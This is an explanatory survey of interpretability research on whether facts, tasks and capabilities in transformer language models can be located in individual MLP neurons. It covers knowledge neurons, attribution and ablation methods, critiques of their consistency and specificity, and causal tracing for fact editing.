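# Locating knowledge, tasks and capabilities in the neurons of language models

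## What does it mean to locate something in a neuron?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Training sets the model's parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. Nobody programs in the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada or that one and one make two, yet the model can answer questions about both. Localisation research is the branch of interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) that tries to find which parts of a model are responsible for a given behaviour. Since about 2020, researchers have reported neurons that hold individual facts, neurons that perform a task such as judging the sentiment of a review, and neurons responsible for broad abilities such as mathematics. Other researchers have examined some of the same neurons and concluded that they do not have these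 roles.

Researchers want to locate knowledge and skills in neurons partly for practical reasons. If a wrong fact were stored in four neurons, an engineer could correct it there and leave everything else alone. If a dangerous skill were stored in a known region, a developer could delete that region before release. Both hopes depend on what "stored in" means, which depends on how the network is built.

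### Inside a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on, so that at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

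$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens to the stream. In "The capital of Canada is", a head at the last word can bring in information from the position of "Canada".

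The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a first matrix, which usually spreads it over a wider hidden layer, often four times as wide as the stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. One hidden unit, measured after the nonlinearity, is a neuron. Neuron $i$ has an input weight vector $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and an output weight vector $v_i$, which is what it adds to the stream when active:

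$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b.$$

The number $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation, and $b$ is a constant. The simplest choice of $f$, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou count 11,008 neurons in each of the 32 layers of Llama-7B, or about 352,000 in total. (They also use the word for parts of attention heads, which is broader than the definition above.) Newer designs are slightly more complicated. Llama 3 has gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two terms with separate input vectors, and DeepSeek-V3 has many alternative MLPs per layer, only a few of which run on any given token.

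Any direction in the vector space could carry information, but Barez and colleagues give the standard reason for looking at individual neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so the hidden layer has preferred axes, unlike the residual stream, and rotating them would change the result of the computation. This makes a single neuron a sensible candidate for carrying a single meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it does, since the network may pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons (superposition).

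### The MLP as a memory

Most claims about neurons and facts go back to an interpretation of the MLP in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls each input vector $k_i$ a key and each output vector $v_i$ a value. The key matches some pattern in the text so far, and the value raises the scores of words likely to follow that pattern. These keys and values are unrelated to the keys and values inside attention heads, as *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

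A toy case with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, the first being the score of "Ottawa" and the second the score of "Toronto", and suppose that after "The capital of Canada is" the stream holds $x = (2, 1)$. Neuron 1 has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(1.5, 0.5)$. Neuron 2 has key $(-1, 3)$ and value $(0, 1)$. The activations are:

- neuron 1: $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 2$
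- neuron 2: $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 1$

The MLP therefore adds $2 \times (1.5, 0.5) + 1 \times (0, 1) = (3, 2)$, and the stream becomes $(5, 3)$. The softmax gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.88, up from 0.73 before the layer. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four words, in which adding $(6, 4, 4, 4)$ to the scores has the same effect as adding $(3, 1, 1, 1)$. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on how it changes the other words' scores as well as the right answer's.

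Geva and colleagues tested whether real neurons behave like this in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these fragments and found at least one for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly in the surface form of the text, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, such as a neuron that responded to text about television shows.

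The evidence for the value side is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often the word that a neuron's value favours most is the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest fragment. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and from layer 11 the rate rose to only 3.5 per cent, though that is thousands of times better than chance. The test assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the output, which may not be true of the lower layers. They also found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and that in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. These results support the idea that neurons detect patterns much more than the idea that one neuron, or a few, supplies the answer to a question. The key-value description is still used, however, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories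 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

### What is located, and in what

Every localisation claim involves two independent choices: the object, which is what the researcher claims to find, and the unit, which is the kind of part they search. Huang, Liu and colleagues looked for mathematical ability in MLP neurons, while *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for it in attention heads. If one search succeeds and the other fails, the results do not contradict each other.

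The choice of object causes more confusion, because the same prompt can be evidence about several objects. For example, *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of prompts that involve four different things. One prompt asks for the correct answer to "1+1=?", and the other asks for Python code for "1+1=?".

A fact is one association between a subject, a relation and an answer. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) writes facts as triples such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and "1+1 equals 2" can be written the same way. The first prompt calls for this fact. The second arguably doesn't, because the computer does the addition when it runs a program that prints 1+1.

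A task is a set of inputs with a scoring rule. For example, a thousand sums scored on whether the model outputs the correct number are one task, and the same sums scored on whether the model writes code that prints the correct number are another.

A capability is an ability that should appear across several tasks and datasets. If arithmetic is a capability of the model, it should appear in both bare sums and school word problems, and coding should appear in programs that don't involve addition. In practice, capabilities are easily confused with tasks. Barez and colleagues note that one line of work defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. Under that definition, finding the units behind a dataset counts as finding the capability, so researchers don't have to check whether the same units matter on a second dataset.

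An operation is a small computation that may be used in many tasks. For example, fetching the first number of a sum could be useful both for answering "1+1=?" and for writing code. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* mentions an attention head in Llama 3.1 8B that tends to attend to the first operand of an expression. Another operation is choosing a word that agrees with "an", which isn't specific to any subject.

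Having a capability also differs from being disposed to use it. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024), a work of philosophical ontology, lists among the marks of a capability that it may or may not be realised. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea inside the network. It defines a capability as the processing that a behaviour requires, and a disposition as the other processing that determines whether the behaviour occurs. Its example is an agent that moves around a grid of coloured tiles. Detecting the red tile and finding the shortest path to it are part of the capability. A module that receives the paths to a red tile and a blue tile, and outputs the moves towards the red one, is a disposition. The paper observes that security researchers and hackers share most of their skills, so in that case the disposition may be easier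 to isolate than the capability.

Suppose that switching off some neurons makes a model reply to "1+1=?" with a line of Python. Its score on the arithmetic task falls to zero, yet it may still be able to add. From the lower score alone, researchers can't tell whether the model needs those neurons to add or to recognise that it is being asked to add.

### Attribution and ablation

To rank hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers use attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output. A simple score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as the activation changes. This score can underestimate the neuron's contribution, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current activation, and probabilities flatten out as they approach one. In the toy example, neuron 1 raises the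 probability of "Ottawa" by 0.38, but its gradient times its activation is only 0.21.

Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradient along the whole way from zero. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be the activation it actually has on the prompt. Dai and colleagues define the neuron's score as

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

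The procedure sets the neuron to 1/20 of its activation, measures the gradient, and repeats this at 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the full value. The average of the 20 gradients, multiplied by $\bar{w}$, approximates the integral. For neuron 1 this gives 0.37, close to the true value of 0.38. Neuron 2, which favours "Toronto", has a negative score.

For a single neuron on a single prompt, the formula reduces to $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is exactly the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. Zeroing a neuron on the same prompt used to score it therefore doesn't independently confirm the score. The informative tests use new wordings of the fact or check what happens to other facts. Yu and Ananiadou object that methods needing many passes through the model are too slow for millions of neurons, so they score each neuron by how much its output vector raises the log probability of the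 answer, which takes one pass.

Ablation means switching a unit off to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. The argument for the mean is that zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, in which case the damage partly reflects later layers receiving an input unlike anything from training. The average removes what was particular to this prompt and leaves the usual background in place, though the result then depends on which text supplied the average. If neuron 1's average activation is 1.5, the toy example comes out like this:

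| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score of "Ottawa" | Score of "Toronto" | Probability of "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 1 (normal) | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (mean ablation) | 1 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 (zero ablation) | 5 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

Neuron 1 looks indispensable under zero ablation but hardly matters under mean ablation. Its effect also depends on neuron 2. The damage from zeroing neuron 1 is 0.38 when neuron 2 is active and 0.22 when neuron 2 is off, so the effects of single neurons do not simply add up to the effect of a group.

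A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that set is left working. Dai and colleagues zero the neurons they have selected and measure the fall in the answer's probability, and Yu and Ananiadou do much the same with their top ten. Both test necessity. (Dai and colleagues also double the activations, to see whether the probability rises.) Necessity tests can mislead in both directions. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which Barez and colleagues mention under the name "hydra effect", and then a unit that the model normally relies on looks unnecessary. A neuron that the model needs to produce any sensible text will also test as necessary for every fact. A localisation claim therefore also needs specificity, meaning that the intervention affects the target and spares the rest,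 and a comparison with randomly chosen neurons is useful. Sufficiency is much harder to meet at this scale, since testing four neurons of Llama-7B would mean ablating the other 352,000 or so.

A researcher can "locate" something in a neuron by reading it out of the neuron's activations, by intervening on the neuron and observing a change in behaviour, or by editing the neuron's weights so that the change lasts. Success with one method is weak evidence about the other two. A neuron's activation may reveal the answer but have no effect on the output, and editing a neuron may change the answer even if that neuron played little part in producing the original one.

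## Is a single fact stored in a few neurons?

The idea that a fact sits in a handful of neurons comes from Dai and colleagues, who called them knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides. Their version has 36,864 neurons, in 12 layers of 3,072, and they reported that about four of these express an average fact. Later writers use the name "knowledge neuron thesis" for the claim that a model recalls a fact through a small set of MLP neurons that researchers can find.

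### From prompts to knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts from the ParaRel dataset, covering 34 relations with an average of eight or nine sentence templates each. For each wording of a fact, the researchers computed every neuron's integrated-gradients score at the blank and kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest.

A list made from one wording can include neurons that respond to grammar or to some word in the template. To remove these, they kept only the neurons that appeared on the lists for most wordings, assuming that different wordings share little besides the fact. The threshold started at 70 per cent of wordings, and for each relation they raised or lowered it in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

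The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore comes largely from the settings and doesn't show how many neurons BERT uses. Niu and colleagues ran the same procedure and reported that, before the adjustment, it gave an average of 0.2 neurons per fact for people's native languages and 10.5 for the instruments that musicians play.

However many there are, these neurons affect the answer. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, which would take it from 0.40 to 0.28. Doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When Dai and colleagues instead picked neurons by how active they were, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent, so a neuron can be very active without mattering much to the answer. However, the 29 per cent drop was measured on the same prompts used to select the neurons, so it is weak evidence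 by itself.

Dai and colleagues ran a more informative test on new text. They collected sentences from the web that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mention the subject but have a random word blanked out. However, only the first group has a blank where the answer belongs, so a neuron that promotes city names in general would produce the same difference. Individual sentences give a stronger hint that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the two names. The sentence that activated the Dublin neurons most describes Dublin as Ireland's capital and largest city, while one of those that activated them least is about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. These examples are the extremes of a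 long list, though.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons linked to them. For each of ten facts per relation, they subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the output weights of about four neurons and added eight times the vector of a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34 per cent of cases, and never when they edited random neurons.

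In another test, they took the 20 neurons that came up most often for a whole relation and set their output weights to zero. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on the other relations rose by 1 per cent. Across the four relations they tried, perplexity on other relations rose by at most 10 per cent. This is the best evidence of specificity in the paper, but it locates a relation, which covers thousands of facts. Consistent with this, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

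### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Niu and colleagues doubted that what these neurons hold counts as knowledge. They applied the same procedure, again in BERT, to choices that involve no fact about the world, such as whether Carl cures "those horses" or "that horses". Their examples came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs from it in a single feature. They put each of 283 combinations of a determiner (this, that, these or those) and a noun into 1,000 different sentences.

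The search identified the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another neuron for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this", 75 per cent with "that", and none of the plural ones. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely.

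But the word "scattered" became less likely too. It doesn't require a plural noun, since "scattered rioting" is good English, but it occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that this only resembles a rule of grammar.

They also found that zeroing the neurons seldom changed the model's choice. BERT preferred the right determiner in all the sentence pairs before the intervention and in 94.8 per cent afterwards. In three similar sets of sentences, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

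This is weak evidence against localisation. The plural neuron is one of the best-localised examples in this literature, because it recurs across nouns and sentences and affects words that were not part of the search. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the neurons hold nothing. If a model kept a fact in forty neurons, the fact would be highly localised, but the model could still recall it after losing four of them.

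If the neurons that favour "Ottawa" are of the same kind as the neuron that favours "these", then finding them shows that the model has a local preference for certain words in certain contexts, and "knowledge" is a doubtful name for that. Niu and colleagues call these preferences "token expression patterns" and hold that the rest of the network determines the final output. They also suggest that facts and grammar rely on the same mechanism, since both yield similar numbers of neurons in similar layers. The similar numbers are weak evidence for this, because the procedure adjusts its threshold until it returns two to five neurons, whatever the subject matter. Researchers still apply the method to new subjects. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to look for neurons that hold a model's knowledge about social bias.

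Niu and colleagues also argue from what knowing a fact involves. Someone who knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa should also agree that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and someone who knows that dentists treat toothache should know that they treat tooth pain. They tested whether edited facts behave like this, using ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one MLP layer. The edits succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on the original wording. When the question ran in the opposite direction, the success rate was about 25 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 33 per cent in LLaMA-2 7B. When it used a related expression, such as "is a linguist" after an edit that changed someone's field of work to linguistics, the rates were 52 and 58 per cent.

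The reversed question is a harsh test. In one example, the edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, and the model is then asked what Rome is the capital of. It answers "Italy", which the edit never made false. The test with related expressions doesn't have this problem, and its failure rate of over 40 per cent suggests that ROME changes an association between words more than a fact. But this is only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons, because ROME doesn't select neurons by attribution.

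### One fact, several wordings

Dai and colleagues' filter assumes that the different wordings of a fact share neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, again with ParaRel. (Huang and colleagues later compared paraphrases in a similar way in their work on capabilities.) They found the neurons for each wording separately and then gave the fact a consistency score:

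$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}.$$

Suppose three wordings of a fact each yield four neurons, and one neuron appears on two of the lists while the others appear only once. There are then 11 different neurons, one of which is shared, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09. If all three lists were identical, the score would be 1. The definition is lenient, since a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of eight wordings.

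Chen and colleagues then set a threshold and called the facts below it inconsistent. They scored neurons with Dai and colleagues' method and two later ones, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on a single method.

| Model | Inconsistent by Dai and colleagues' method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
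| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The percentages depend on where the threshold lies. When an algorithm set the threshold to separate the two groups as well as possible, all three methods agreed on 53 per cent of facts in GPT-2 and 70 per cent in each of the LLaMA models. The average scores, which are for Dai and colleagues' method, are more informative. Even among the facts that pass the threshold, only about a fifth of the neurons come up for more than one wording.

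A low score might come from the cut-off alone, if a neuron just makes the list for one wording and just misses it for the next. Chen and colleagues' next experiment makes this less likely to be the whole story. They found the neurons for one wording, set the corresponding weights to zero and checked whether the model had also lost the answer to the other wordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the erasure carried over with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. In GPT-2, the scores were 0.47 and 0.09. (Even on the wording that had supplied the neurons, the score for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b was only 0.34.)

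When they erased the neurons of all the wordings together, the erasure also affected the other wordings, and the score rose from 0.04 to 0.40. But this damaged the model. The score for leaving unrelated facts alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 105 per cent.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the original assumption with one they call query localization. Under this assumption, the neurons for an inconsistent fact are tied to the query, meaning the particular wording, so another wording of the same fact may use different neurons. The assumption also holds that attention heads select which neurons become active for each query.

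To support the first part, they suppressed or amplified neurons while the model answered one wording. For inconsistent facts, changing that wording's neurons had a large effect on the answer's probability, and changing the other wordings' neurons had a much smaller effect. For the second part, they identified positions that receive high attention scores, which they call knowledge synapses, and suppressed those scores. The activations of that wording's neurons fell sharply, while those of the other wordings' neurons and of random neurons hardly changed.

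The evidence for selection by attention is the weaker of the two. Every MLP neuron receives its input from a stream that attention heads have written to, so disturbing attention will disturb whichever neurons are active. The neurons of the other wordings were already mostly inactive, so their activation could not fall much. The experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, as nearly everything in a transformer does, but it gives less evidence about whether attention chooses between alternative stores of a fact.

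Chen and colleagues' own editing method also complicates their account. It ranks neurons by their average score across wordings, minus a penalty for how much the score varies:

$$CAS = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and the two $\beta$s are adjustable weights. Erasing the neurons that rank highest on this measure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, up from 0.04, and perplexity rose by only 9 per cent. So even these facts have some neurons that matter for several wordings, and a list made from a single wording tends to miss them. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) follows a similar strategy across languages as well as wordings, combining a neuron's scores with an estimate of how uncertain they are.

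### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows where BERT or LLaMA stores a fact, so none of these experiments could check whether they had found the right neurons. Comparing neurons with those chosen by an attribution method measures only agreement with that method, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out. One way around this problem is to put the information in a known place first.

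In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of the neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised it. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

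All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, found more than 80 per cent of the right neurons in three of the four models when 0.1 per cent of neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5 per cent. Since it selected five times as many neurons as there were to find, at least four-fifths of its selections were wrong. Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients method did worse than Hard Concrete and a similar method, Slimming. Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a mask over all the neurons at once to find a small set that still lets the model produce the text, while integrated gradients scores one neuron at a time.

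In their other test, Chang and colleagues used passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as addresses, poems and Bible verses. They switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that a method had picked for one passage, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that passage and on the other memorised ones.

| Method | GPT2-XL, target passage | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
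|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| One-by-one ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Highest activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ablating the selected neurons always harms recall of the target passage most, so the methods do find neurons that matter more to that passage than to others. But half a per cent of the neurons in GPT2-XL is about 1,500, which is a lot for a single passage, and the model still gets much of the passage right without them. Spreading the same number of ablations over many layers erased more of the passage than concentrating them in one layer, except for a layer near the bottom, where ablations damaged recall of every passage.

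The losses on other passages followed a pattern. Removing the neurons for one address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other. Chang and colleagues leave open whether Hard Concrete fails to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. They also stress that reciting a passage differs from knowing a fact, because a fact should survive rewording, so their results don't directly refute the knowledge neuron thesis. But the recitation of one fixed text should be easier to locate than a fact with many wordings, and even there nobody found a small set of neurons that served only one passage.

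Boglioni and colleagues made the test more realistic by training on general text at the same time. They added invented people's personal details to this text and let the details of each group of people change only a random 5 per cent of the weights. Then they used three methods for removing information to delete some of the details, and checked which weights each method had changed. They measured the probability that a storing weight scores higher than a weight elsewhere on an index of how the method changed it, so 0.5 means chance. The best method reached 0.515 on email addresses in a model with a billion parameters. These methods are designed for removal and differ from Dai and colleagues' attribution, so the result mainly shows that a method can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it. In both studies, the researchers also made the information local by design, and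 ordinary training may spread it much more widely.

### Neurons that serve every fact

Dai and colleagues' filter removes neurons that appear for only some wordings of a fact, but it fails to remove neurons that appear for every wording of every fact. This seems not to have mattered much in BERT, where they found little overlap between the neurons for different relations, but it matters more in other models.

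*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the attribution on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each came up for at least 16 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas the thesis predicts a fall. The paper concludes that these neurons route information and push the model towards function words such as "the". It compares them to a highway sign, which doesn't store the destinations even though changing it has large effects on where cars go.

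The distinction between influence and storage is good, but the experiment is small and the rise in probability needs an explanation. Zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should have lowered the probability, since the score measures that drop. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. If it included such neurons, the result provides little evidence about the neurons Dai and colleagues meant.

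A larger study found a similar lack of specificity and tried to repair it. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, worked with Llama-2-7B, which generates text from left to right and has gated MLPs. They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model could answer with a single letter even when the answer was a long phrase. After scoring the neurons with a version of integrated gradients, they multiplied each score by

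$$\log \frac{N}{n + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the number of questions whose list includes the neuron. With 552 questions, a neuron on one list gets a weight of 5.6 and a neuron on 275 lists gets 0.7. They also removed neurons that stood for option letters or very common words. This left about 13 neurons per question on school subjects and 15 on facts in six languages.

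They measured specificity by dividing the neurons' effect on the question at hand by their effect on questions from unrelated fields. For school subjects, the ratio was 1.0 with their adaptation of Dai and colleagues' method, meaning the "knowledge neurons" affected unrelated questions just as much. With the refined method, the ratio was 5.6 when the neurons were suppressed and 4.4 when they were amplified. For the facts in different languages, the ratio for suppression was 36.0 with the refined method and 1.8 with the older one.

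So better filtering can recover specificity in a current kind of model, but the test doesn't show how fine that specificity is. The unrelated questions came from other fields, so a neuron that helps with biology in general would appear specific to a particular biology question. A stricter comparison would use another question from the same subject.

### What the neurons seem to follow

The part of the thesis that has held up best is that a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands can strongly affect whether a model answers a given prompt correctly. Yu and Ananiadou showed this in Llama-7B with 3,141 questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Zeroing ten neurons for each question lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent. Zeroing 300 neurons by their definition, 100 in the MLPs and 200 in attention heads, cut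 the original probability by 99.6 per cent, while zeroing 300 random ones cut it by 0.14 per cent.

Their figures also suggest why removing so few neurons can do so much damage. When the answer was a language, the MLP neurons that supported the right answer had scores totalling 77.4, but the total for all MLP neurons was only 2.5, so the neurons that counted against it must have contributed about −75. The scores add up only approximately. The top 100 neurons contributed 6.4, which is 8 per cent of the support for the answer but more than the net total of 2.5. Removing them can therefore change the answer even though most of its support comes from thousands of other neurons, which means that a neuron can be decisive for an answer without being where the model stores it.

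Many of the neurons that directly raise the answer's score are in the deeper layers, and Yu and Ananiadou also looked for the earlier neurons that activate them. They identified these "query neurons" by checking how well each one's output matches the input weights of the later neurons. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for a question reduced the answer's probability by 95 per cent in Llama-7B. Answering even one prompt therefore depends on a chain of neurons in different layers, and attribution methods that measure only direct contributions find only the last neurons in that chain.

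Neurons that recur across prompts usually seem to follow something broader than one fact. Of the top 300 neurons that directly promote the answer, about 14 per cent in Llama-7B and 28 per cent in GPT2-large were common to more than half of the questions of one type, such as questions about countries. One neuron in GPT2-large promotes several countries, including Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland. It can help the model produce a country, but other parts of the network have to determine which one. Dai and colleagues' relation neurons and Niu and colleagues' plural neuron also follow something broader than one fact.

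A neuron could also respond to the subject of a fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a 2026 paper, looks for MLP neurons that respond consistently to different prompts about the same entity, such as Paris. It reports such neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B for a substantial subset of entities. Suppressing an entity's neurons made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating a single one was often enough to steer the model towards facts about the entity.

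This is the strongest recent evidence for something like the original thesis, but it points to neurons for entities rather than for single facts. If (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had its own neurons, switching them off should leave the model able to name Ireland's currency, whereas switching off a neuron for Ireland should harm both answers. The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B favours neurons for entities, which give access to knowledge about a subject but need not store any of it. The other models in the study gave weaker and less consistent results, so it isn't clear that single neurons for entities are common.

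## Does editing a fact show where it was stored?

Attribution and ablation can show that a unit matters for an answer, but not that it stores anything. Editing looks like a more direct test. If researchers rewrite the weights where they think a fact is stored, and the model then gives the new answer however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other facts, it's natural to conclude that they found the right place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued this way about whole MLP layers, a coarser unit than the neuron, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

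### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the hidden states that carry a fact. A hidden state is the residual stream's vector at one token and one layer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
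2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved state back in its place, and let the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of that state is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$IE = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer}).$$

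Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.92 in the clean run and almost 0 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raises it to 0.30, the state has an indirect effect of about 0.30, roughly a third of the probability that the noise removed.

The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of these points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those states matter because the middle MLPs then process them.

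They hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. However, causal tracing locates activations that carry information, and those activations may come from weights in other layers.

How sharply the trace points to the middle layers also depends on how researchers run it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects.

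Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, because the model never met such inputs in training. In another task, certain attention heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. They normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. (Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak, since swapping gave more concentrated results on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.)

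The metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. When they swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 if they measured the answer's probability, but 1.22 if they measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and the other subject's answer. When they used noise instead, the corresponding ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect only with noise and the score gap.

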